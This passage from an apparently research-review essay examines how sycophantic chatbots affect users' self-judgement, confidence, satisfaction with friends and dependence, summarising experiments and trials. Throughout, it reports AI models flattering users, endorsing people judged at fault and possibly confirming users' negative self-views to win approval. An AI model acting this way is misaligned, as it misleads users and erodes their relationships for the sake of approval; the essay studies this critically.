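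If the harm comes from losing people's support, a chatbot could be safer than a friend for someone who needs to ask the same question eight times. But a friend's impatience also limits how often that person asks. With a chatbot, people could keep getting brief relief without ever learning to tolerate the doubt, and if they saw less of their friends as a result, they might lose support anyway.

Seeking reassurance can also be associated with less trust in the person who gives it. Evraire, Dozois and Wilde (2022), in *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust*, used daily diaries from 110 heterosexual couples. Among women with an anxious attachment style, who tend to worry about losing their partner, more reassurance-seeking was associated with lower trust the next day. The same was true of men who tend to avoid closeness. A bad day in the relationship could explain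 both the reassurance-seeking and the lower trust, but the result fits Coyne's idea that reassurance doesn't settle the question.

### Where the forecasts disagree

In both bodies of research, flattery can feel good and do harm later, and self-esteem matters. The findings differ on who is harmed and how.

| Question | Forecast from filters | Forecast from praise and reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| How do insecure people react at first? | They feel closer to their ideal | They enjoy it, then start to doubt it |
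| How do confident people react? | They gain little or feel worse | They accept it and take on harder tasks |
| Why does harm follow? | Their ordinary self looks worse by comparison | They fear falling short of the praise, or don't believe it |
| Does it help to know the praise is exaggerated? | Hardly | It weakens belief more than pleasure |
| What would sustain a cycle? | Dissatisfaction with the ordinary self | Brief relief followed by doubt |

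The forecasts for confident people are the easiest to test against each other. An experiment could measure self-esteem, randomly assign people to inflated praise, modest praise or none, and let them choose between hard and easy tasks. If confident people did worst after inflated praise, that would favour the filter forecast. If they chose the hardest tasks, that would favour Brummelman's, although they might also choose tasks that were beyond them.

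Research on praise deserves more weight than filter research when a chatbot simply praises people, particularly for predicting how they first react. Most of the filter evidence on self-esteem comes from make-up that confident women didn't like, which has no obvious counterpart in a compliment. Filter research is more relevant to chatbots that rewrite people's work, because users can compare the two versions. It also has better evidence about repeated use by adults. The children in *That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* received a single note from a stranger, which is very different from daily conversations with a companion AI.

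Swann's theory also points to a danger that neither beauty filters nor inflated praise would suggest, which is that a sycophantic chatbot may agree with users who think badly of themselves. In an example from Du and colleagues, someone who has failed an exam concludes that their whole future is ruined, and a chatbot replies that they are probably right. Kwang and Swann found that people with negative views of themselves seem to stop looking for agreement when they risk rejection, as in dating, and prefer it when they feel secure, as in many marriages. Because users don't risk rejection by a chatbot, those with negative views of themselves might over time come to prefer one that confirms those views over one that praises them, and a chatbot trained on their approval could learn to confirm them.

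## Does one validating conversation change how people judge themselves?

People who have just talked to a validating chatbot feel surer that they are right, and in one set of experiments they also rated themselves more highly relative to other people. In contrast, women in experiments who posted or edited selfies mostly felt worse within minutes. So far, people's first reactions to chatbots fit the predictions from research on praise better than those from research on filters. But nearly all the chatbot participants rated themselves before anything outside the chat could contradict what the chatbot had told them.

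### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

The best-known experiments are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which appeared in *Science* in March. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case the forum had voted that they were.
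- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models endorsed it 48 percentage points more often on average, or about 87% of the time. They sided with the Reddit posters 51% of the time and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

Cheng and colleagues summarise this as AI affirming users "49% more often" than humans. According to Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, the figure covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts. It must mean percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was 0%, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The gap is therefore bigger than it sounds, since a 49% relative increase on 39% would give only 58%.

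However, these rates leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. The median model's rate for the advice requests is based on only the 885 answers that did one or the other, so most of its answers to those requests seem to have done neither. The researchers also chose Reddit posts where the forum had ruled against the writer, so the human rate was zero by design. A careful adviser who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would also look sycophantic on this measure, though probably not half the time.

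The 11 models included GPT-4o, which is old by now, but newer models have the same tendency. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, described 1,591 conflicts to GPT-5.4-mini, once from each person's side, without instructing it to be agreeable. In a quarter of the conflicts, it told both people that they weren't at fault.

### Who was in the wrong?

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first two, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves as the poster in one of four conflicts from Reddit. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or told them they were at fault. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise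 or otherwise make amends.

In the third, more realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of what they had done.

The table shows the estimated difference that sycophancy made, in points on a seven-point scale.

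| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
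| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether the reply had a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. In the second, they varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. Neither the tone nor the supposed writer changed how much the sycophantic reply affected people's judgement of the conflict.

We can roughly convert the live-chat results into *d*. With about 400 people in each group, the confidence interval for feeling in the right (0.81 to 1.26) implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so one conversation had a moderate effect of about 0.6. The same calculation gives a small effect, about 0.25, on willingness to repair the relationship.

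In an October 2025 preprint of the paper, which has the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that models affirmed users 50% more than humans did, with a gap of 47 points on advice requests. The figures in the *Science* version are 49% and 48 points. The preprint had two experiments with 1,604 participants. The *Science* version added the experiment on who had supposedly written the reply, which brought the total to 2,405. The main estimates from the two original experiments didn't change.

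The experiments with imagined conflicts are the easiest to criticise because participants had no real relationship to lose and no memory of what had happened, so the reply was one of the few things they could base their judgement on. The live chat, in which people discussed their own lives, is a better guide to ordinary use, and its effects were much smaller. The effect on feeling in the right was half as large as in the first experiment, and the effect on willingness to repair the relationship was little more than a third as large.

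But in the live chat, nobody knows who was really at fault. The researchers asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and a disapproving chatbot may have talked them into an apology they didn't owe. The live chat therefore shows that the chatbot's responses influence people, but not that the people it validated ended up with a less accurate view of themselves.

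Participants also only reported what they intended to do, and the researchers didn't check whether they later apologised. The closest measure of behaviour is the letters they wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received the disapproving response apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. That big difference is harder to explain as people just choosing a higher number on a scale.

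One reason may be that the sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. People may have felt more in the right because they had spent the conversation thinking about their own side, even if they weren't especially flattered.

### People like being agreed with

Participants thought the sycophantic answers were better, trusted their source more and were more inclined to return to it. Cheng and colleagues describe a 13% increase in this inclination in both the first experiment and the live chat, meaning that the average rating was 13% higher, not that an extra 13% of people would return.

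Naveed and Fain found a similar preference by making a chatbot less agreeable than usual. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. They told another version to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the last no special instructions.

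People found the objective version less satisfying and less respectful than any of the others, rating it 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect on a five-point scale. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was still right 82% of the time at the end, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Participants never saw those results, so they didn't knowingly choose the less reliable chatbot. They may also have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both at once.

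Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. A company may therefore gain little user approval by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, but could lose a fair amount by making it more candid. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 fits this pattern.

### Better than average

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring how well people think of themselves, which is different from feeling right about one quarrel. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total.

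*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, another with one instructed to question them, and a third with one given no instructions. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their opinion on gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5, and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

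Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the group that talked about pets. These changes are small, as might be expected after a brief chat about a familiar issue.

Sycophantic chatbots also increased people's belief that they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is the most direct evidence against the prediction that validation lowers people's view of themselves, at least in the short run. The result is a little odd, because a chatbot's agreement with someone about gun control is almost no evidence of their empathy. Perhaps people feel generally clever when a source that seems impartial agrees with them. People did see the sycophantic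 chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. However, participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) easily told more and less sycophantic chatbots apart when researchers asked them to rate sycophancy.

Like the ideal-actual gap, a "better than average" rating can rise for two reasons. People may think more of themselves or less of the average person. Someone who has just heard that they are right about abortion could easily lower their opinion of everyone who disagrees. Their self-rating might then stay the same, and only separate ratings of themselves and other people would show this.

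The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effect of validation from that of one-sided information. Some chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others only validated or disagreed. The sycophantic chatbots left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable ones, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation also made people enjoy the conversation more. Praise alone may therefore be pleasant without changing political opinions much, but it could still change people's opinions of themselves, since the praise is about them.

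### Compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group. They tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. So the one-point difference in the live chat could mean that agreement made people more confident, that disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both.

Rathje's experiments hint at how much of the difference came from validation, because they did include a control group that discussed something else. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up about five points apart from those who talked to the disagreeable one in how extreme their political views were, and the sycophantic chatbot accounted for slightly more than half of that gap. If the effect split the same way in the live chats about real conflicts, validation raised people's sense of being right by about half a point and disapproval lowered it by about the same amount. That's only a guess,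 since people may take criticism of their conduct harder than criticism of their politics.

Most people use a chatbot's default behavior rather than choosing a flatterer or a critic, so it matters how the default compares. In Rathje's experiment, GPT-4o without instructions didn't make people's attitudes significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers. Naveed and Fain found that participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the four versions of the chatbot. Perhaps talking a subject through makes people surer of themselves no matter what response they get.

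Disagreement seemed to make some people less confident. Confidence fell in 14% of the discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% for the ordinary one. But it also fell in 10% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version, which is hard to explain if flattery protects confidence. Each version had only about 50 people, and the overall difference in how often confidence fell narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = .056), so I wouldn't read much into how the versions rank.

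*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found a clearer effect of ordinary chatbots. Both a default model and one instructed to be sycophantic made people more confident and less likely to discover the right answer. People who got unbiased feedback discovered it five times as often. So an ordinary chatbot may already provide most of the validation that matters, and experiments that compare it with a more flattering one will tend to find little difference.

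### Judging one's own ability

Work is a better subject for these experiments than politics or quarrels because researchers can check who is right. For *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with the help of a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic chatbot. Before and after each task, the students rated how sure they were that each of 12 statements about it was true or false, on a scale from −100 to 100. A student who was 80 points sure of an answer scored 80 if it was correct and −80 if it was wrong.

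Students scored worse on this measure after using the more sycophantic chatbot, but the number of statements they got right didn't differ reliably. Sycophancy seems to have affected their confidence in their beliefs more than the beliefs themselves. The students also did worse at fixing the programs.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to including an outside check, because students could see whether a change improved the program regardless of the chatbot's feedback. Yet the check didn't fully protect them, perhaps because a poor result shows that something is wrong but not which belief to give up. They had only 10 to 15 minutes per program, and a student with a week might have found the mistaken belief.

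However, the sycophantic chatbot also gave worse advice. When a question contained a misconception, an AI judge rated the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the more sycophantic one 23% of the time. Bad information could explain the students' poor results even if the validation had no effect on them.

In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, sycophancy did no visible harm to people's work. They asked 198 people to draft two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions of the chatbot. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality didn't differ significantly between versions. Writing a complaint is easy enough that many people may not have needed frank criticism. An AI model graded the emails, and the researchers didn't report what the writers thought of their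 own work.

Two other studies compared how well people thought they did with their actual scores, but looked at help from AI instead of praise. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments, with 246 and 452 people, on logic problems like those used in law school admissions. In the first, people with access to AI scored about three points higher than a comparison standard but overestimated their scores by about four points.

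*Beyond Access* (2026) suggests the opposite. Among undergraduates learning statistics, 19% of those with unrestricted access to AI overestimated how well they would do without help, compared with 33% of those who had no AI. Those with AI also underestimated themselves more often (42% compared with 33%).

These results may be compatible because the people solving logic problems rated a performance that the AI had contributed to, while the statistics students rated what they could do alone. Someone who regularly sees a chatbot produce better answers than their own could come to rate their unaided ability lower, much as a filter user might rate their unfiltered face lower. That would fit what filter research predicts for chatbots that rewrite people's work. But the difference may also have arisen simply because the students with AI knew they had relied on it.

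### Self-esteem

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured self-esteem after five days of conversations, rather than one, in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*. They asked 52 students in Singapore to spend one working week talking to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes each evening, and another writing a journal, in random order. The students reported lower self-esteem after the week with ChatGPT than after the week of journaling (*d* = −0.29).

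I wouldn't treat this result as evidence that companion AI lowers self-esteem, although it fits the filter forecast. The researchers didn't measure self-esteem before either week, so journaling may have raised it while ChatGPT had no effect, or ChatGPT may have raised it by less than journaling did. Self-esteem was also one of about ten exploratory outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. Of the 86 students who signed up, 34 dropped out or were excluded. The instructions were for a friendly chatbot, not a flattering one, so it isn't clear how much validation the students received. I'd treat the result as a reason to measure self-esteem again, with a baseline.

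None of these experiments measured the ideal-actual gap. Sycophancy should narrow it at first. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the image that users want to have of themselves, which is close to telling them that they already match their ideal. Whether people then keep the same ideal or start to want more is unknown.

### Had anything contradicted them yet?

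The filter forecast predicts that praise does harm only once it stops or something contradicts it. These experiments refute the claim that chatbots that agree with and praise their users make them feel worse straight away, but they end too early to test the forecast. In the example of Ravi and his short stories, they would end with the month of praise. Cheng's participants, for instance, wrote to the person they had quarrelled with but never got a reply that could contradict the chatbot.

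Niu's students, who hadn't yet looked in an ordinary mirror, also felt better after seeing their filtered faces. The women in the selfie experiments had all seen an unfiltered photo of themselves. Filters and chatbots may therefore seem to differ partly because some participants had just faced an outside check and others hadn't.

There is little evidence so far that the boost is temporary, so that theory can't be used to explain away every good result. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* describes insecure people who gain confidence from AI and then face reality unprepared, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't test the idea. The closest thing to a test over time is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), in which Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that sycophantic AI felt good in the moment but didn't bring later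 benefits.

Researchers could test the idea in a single session by adding one step to Cheng's live chat. After rating themselves, people would read a plausible and fairly hurt reply from the other person, then rate themselves again. A third group would read the same reply without having talked to a chatbot. If the validated people ended up with a lower opinion of themselves than this group, the prediction from filter research would have passed its first real test. If the two groups rated themselves about the same, the validation would have done no harm that outlasted the chat. If the validated people still felt just as much in the right after reading the reply, the chatbot would have made them harder to correct, which we wouldn't expect from any of the filter experiments.

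## Do weeks of AI validation make other people seem less satisfying?

Filter research also predicts that after weeks with a chatbot that always takes their side, people will hold their friends to a higher standard and find their ordinary replies less satisfying. A single session can't test this because it ends before participants talk to their friends again.

The main test is a three-week randomised trial that Ibrahim and colleagues reported in May 2026. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who talked to a neutral one. They didn't spend less time with others, and their opinion of themselves hardly changed. The trial was the fourth of five studies, which included 3,075 Americans in total. The researchers publicly recorded their plans for each study in advance.

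### What people want from friends

People don't seem to start out judging friends and chatbots by the same standard, although the prediction assumes they do. In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice about. They then rated how important various kinds of support would be if they discussed it with someone close to them or with a chatbot.

People wanted much more emotional support, meaning understanding and care, from a person than from a chatbot (*d* = 0.77). They also wanted much more esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths, from a person (*d* = 0.64), and somewhat more certainty about what to do next (*d* = 0.29). They wanted about as much practical information from either.

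The second study tested what flattery adds. In it, 391 people discussed their situation with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version had instructions to agree with users and support their views. The neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side, and a second pass through the model removed any remaining affirming language.

People rated the sycophantic version higher on emotional support (0.54), esteem support (0.73) and certainty (0.39), but not on information (0.07). So sycophancy mostly added what people usually look for in friends. But participants didn't rate their friends, so the study doesn't show that the chatbot was as supportive as a friend.

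In the third study, 592 people named the person they would normally ask for advice, talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18). The average person in this group expected more effort than about 57% of the neutral group. The sycophantic chatbot's users also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26).

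The second result may matter more in practice. Someone who feels they have talked enough may not call the friend who would have disagreed with them. But the participants only made predictions, and the researchers didn't check whether they called anyone. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Some people may have found the neutral version cold, which would have made their friends seem easier to talk to.

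### The three-week trial

For the trial, the researchers recruited adults who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had four conversations a week, each with at least seven turns, on topics they picked from a list of 16. Many of these topics involved a questionable choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do the most harm there.

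The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. "Primary" outcomes are those the researchers named in advance as their main tests.

| Outcome | With the sycophantic chatbot | *d* | Primary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world interactions | Lower | 0.20* | No |
| Preference for close others over AI for advice | Weaker | 0.19* | Yes |
| How much better people understood them than the AI did | Smaller difference | 0.25* | No |
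| Time spent with others | No reliable difference | 0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | No reliable difference | 0.08 | Yes |
| Intellectual humility | No reliable difference | 0.01 | Yes |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No reliable difference | 0.06 | Yes |

*Statistically significant.

Participants' satisfaction with their social lives averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups were fairly satisfied, but the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group.

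People in the sycophantic group still preferred to get advice from friends and family, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for 59% of it. Becoming more certain didn't explain the difference, so the chatbot seems to have appealed to people as an adviser because they felt understood.

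Rathje and colleagues found that a short sycophantic chat made people more likely to think themselves better than average, while filter research predicts that validated people eventually think less of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues found neither effect on self-ratings after three weeks. Their results are compatible with a true effect between about −0.05 and 0.17, so they could have missed a small boost but probably not a large change in either direction. The boost after one chat may fade, or people may find agreement about politics more flattering than agreement about their sleep.

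People in the sycophantic group showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above the specific people in their lives (*d* = 0.11, p = .08). The evidence is weak, but if the effect is real, it would be another sign that they had come to think less of their friends and relatives.

Cheng and colleagues found that one sycophantic chat made people surer they were right about a quarrel. But twelve such chats had no detectable effect on people's general intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they might be wrong. Emotional well-being was also about the same in the sycophantic, neutral and challenging groups.

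### Did people's standards rise?

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI can raise the bar for human relationships. But they measured satisfaction, not the bar. As with the ideal-actual gap, two different changes can produce the same result:

shortfall = understanding expected − understanding received

Suppose Nadia's friends understand her at a level of 5 out of 7, which she thinks is normal. Her shortfall is 0. If three weeks with a chatbot lead her to expect a 6, the shortfall becomes 1. It also becomes 1 if she still expects a 5 but her friends' understanding drops to 4 because they're annoyed that she took a chatbot's advice and skipped a birthday party.

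Some evidence supports the first explanation. People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied even though they felt about as well understood by other people as the neutral group did. We would expect this if their friends had stayed the same and their standards had gone up.

The researchers infer that people became less satisfied because the sycophantic chatbot made them feel almost as understood as their friends did. In the neutral group, people felt that others understood them 0.56 points better than the chatbot did, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points. This smaller difference accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. How well people felt the chatbot understood them didn't account for the fall by itself.

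The result is consistent with a raised standard but is poor evidence for one. The difference is people's rating of how well others understand them minus their rating of how well the chatbot does. The sycophantic chatbot raised the chatbot rating. The rating of other people probably goes with satisfaction in any group, since people who feel understood by their friends tend to enjoy their company. The difference would therefore respond to the chatbot and also predict satisfaction, even if nobody ever compared the chatbot with their friends.

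Another possible explanation is that the chats made people think worse of whoever they had complained about. The researchers tested this in another experiment with 1,099 people. One sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This is evidence against the explanation, though blame could still build up over 12 conversations.

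Ibrahim and colleagues didn't rule out that people's relationships really got worse. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other groups' advice, and people had stronger intentions to follow it. Someone who refuses to help a friend because a chatbot encouraged them to may well have a less satisfying week with that friend. The researchers think people's perceptions changed, not their behaviour, because they spent as much time with others as before. But time spent together doesn't measure how people treated each other.

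### Comparing friends instead of faces

If the researchers are right, people in the trial compared their friends with a chatbot and thought less of their friends as a result. This could work in much the same way as social self-comparison, in which people end up thinking less of themselves. In both cases, frequent exposure to something flattering could make the ordinary version look inadequate.

A person disappointed by their sister can call her less often and talk to the chatbot more, whereas a person disappointed by their face can't replace it. The sister might also notice and try harder, which a face can't do. Someone whose standards have risen may sincerely believe that their friends have become worse listeners, while someone who dislikes their nose sees the flaw as their own.

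Research on attraction provides a closer parallel, and a warning. In 1989, the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and two colleagues reported that men who had looked at nude centrefolds felt less love for their own partners. Kenrick was extending research on contrast effects to social situations (Slate, 2016). It is easy to believe that a very attractive alternative makes a partner seem worse, and people widely cited the study as evidence that pornography is harmful.

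The finding didn't replicate. Rhonda Balzarini ran three trials with ten times as many participants and found that the pictures made no difference to men's attraction to their partners or love for them, according to IFLScience. Kenrick suggested that men had seen so much pornography since the 1980s that it might already have made them less attracted to their partners. Earlier exposure may be a problem for the filter experiments too, but it is also a convenient way to explain away contrary evidence.

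Chatbots may still have an effect even if centrefolds don't. They respond to the user, and 12 conversations about one's own problems are much more exposure than a few photographs. But the failed replications are a good reason to repeat the trial before relying on it.

### How much weight can the result bear?

Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome that the researchers listed in advance, which is better than noticing it afterwards. It wasn't one of the trial's four primary outcomes, three of which showed no reliable effect. The researchers corrected for comparing several groups (p = .022 after correction), but not for the number of outcomes they looked at. With many outcomes, one or two could reach significance by chance.

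In the paper's main text, the researchers compare satisfaction only between the sycophantic and neutral groups, so either chatbot could have caused the difference. A chatbot that calmly lays out both sides of a quarrel might help people get on with their friends, in which case the sycophantic one did no harm and merely failed to help. Comparing both groups with the group without AI could have shown which explanation was right, but that group answered only the first and last surveys and had no conversations or weekly questions in between.

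Still, comparison with a neutral chatbot comes closer to isolating the effect of agreement than comparison with a disapproving one, as in Cheng's live chats. But hardly anyone uses a chatbot with all the affirmation removed.

The trial probably understates what happens in daily life in some ways. The chatbot forgot each conversation when it ended, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models become more sycophantic when they have personal information about the user. Even without memory, people in the sycophantic group felt better understood as the weeks went on, though none of the other reactions the researchers measured after each conversation grew this way. The trial also lasted only three weeks, and the researchers say they don't know whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years.

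In other respects, the trial may overstate the effect, because participants had to discuss personal dilemmas 12 times in three weeks, on topics chosen to make flattery risky. People who mostly use chatbots for tasks like spreadsheets get much less flattery about their personal lives.

The effect didn't seem to be confined to isolated people. The effects on the primary outcomes didn't depend on the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness or their prior trust in AI advice. The researchers argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. This is true if most users become slightly less satisfied with their friends and stay that way. It would matter much less if satisfaction recovered a week after the chats stopped, which the researchers didn't check.

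### Taking the chatbot away

If chatbots make other people less satisfying, people who give up chatbots should find others more satisfying. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Two of the researchers had also worked on the three-week trial. The team paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and used a browser extension to block more than 30 assistants.

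People who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.14 standard deviations more satisfied with their social interactions than people who gave it up for a day, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .053). The difference is in the direction we would expect if AI had raised people's standards for social interactions, and its size isn't far from the 0.20 in the earlier trial.

But people may have become more satisfied for other reasons. Those who went without AI for two weeks also saw more people in person (0.18) and felt less lonely. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A similar share said they felt more present or genuine in conversation. These changes could have made people more satisfied whether or not a chatbot had been flattering them.

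Most of these people hadn't been using ChatGPT for validation. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. The experiment is therefore better evidence about using AI in general than about sycophancy. Participants also knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better for it.

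The two trials also found different effects on time spent with others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people spent the same amount of time with others whether they talked to a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. Zhao and colleagues found that contact increased when people gave up AI. Both could be right, because using any chatbot takes time and replaces some requests for help from other people, whether or not it flatters the user.

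Over longer periods, companion AI use and time with people do seem to be linked. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively or more for companionship spent less time with others in person (coefficients of −0.17 and −0.14). But the researchers measured both at the same time, so people who already had little company may have turned to chatbots.

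### Users who say their standards have changed

The researchers in these trials did not directly ask people what they expect from a friend or partner. Interviewers have asked this, mainly of people in romantic relationships with chatbots. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 people described relationships with AI companions that they had begun between the ages of 18 and 25. Several said the experience had raised their expectations of human partners.

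Not all of this sounds harmful. One woman's former boyfriend never listened to her. Talking to a chatbot that listened made her decide to look for a partner who would too. If her standard was too low before, raising it helped her. Other changes are more worrying. One man started wanting a more "obedient" partner, although he knew this was unrealistic. Another judged people against the chatbot Grok, which he treated as a perfect model, and thought this made him a better judge of them.

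Higher ideals didn't always make people more demanding. One woman felt that she had already had her ideal relationship with her AI companion, and said she could now accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family. Someone like her might report no dissatisfaction with a husband because she no longer looks to him for love, so satisfaction ratings would miss the change.

Other interviewers have heard similar accounts. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), about Chinese women who use an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul, calls this the "ideal partner effect". But the women also lowered their expectations of the chatbot when it forgot things or gave scripted replies, so the comparison didn't always favour the AI. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on companion AI, one user wrote that the chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet the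 user's expectations. Another practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then felt confident enough to confess their feelings to a crush.

Eight of the people interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) saw an AI relationship as a complement to a human one, while some others had become less tolerant of disagreement and compromise. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues more generally that conversation that is always available and affirming makes relationships that need patience harder to sustain, but it doesn't test this claim.

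These accounts show that some users notice their standards have risen, as the heavy filter users in Delhi did. They can't show how common this is or whether chatbots caused it. Many of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to AI because they lacked support from other people, so some were probably dissatisfied with human company before they started. One participant thought that talking to both people and AI had kept her expectations realistic. Talking to both may also explain why the average effect in the trial was small, since its participants kept seeing their friends as often as before.

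### Which chatbot do people choose?

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, labelled only A, B and C, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance) chose the sycophantic version, regardless of the order they tried them in. This makes a raised standard more of a concern, because people may not pick a franker chatbot even when they can.

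People who chose the validating version tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective.

Each conversation lasted only three turns, so participants could notice warmth but had little chance to find out whether the advice was any good. Nearly half of them also chose one of the less flattering versions. Still, offering a choice of styles evidently won't steer most people away from flattery, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers will have to make the models themselves less sycophantic.

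## Do people come to depend on AI validation, and who is most at risk?

When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between chatbots, most picked the flattering one after only three turns. Finding out whether people come to depend on such a chatbot takes much longer. Beauty filter research predicts that insecurity and validation will reinforce each other, and that the risk will depend on people's prior self-esteem.

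Trials lasting two to four weeks support part of the first prediction. After talking to a chatbot about personal matters, people want to do it again somewhat more than before. With a very friendly chatbot, this can happen even as they enjoy the conversations less. But no trial has shown that validation makes people more insecure, and none has properly tested the role of self-esteem. Most of the trials measured loneliness, mood or emotional dependence (how much people feel they need the chatbot and how upset they are without it).

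### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette without much enjoying it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gap between wanting and liking in 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

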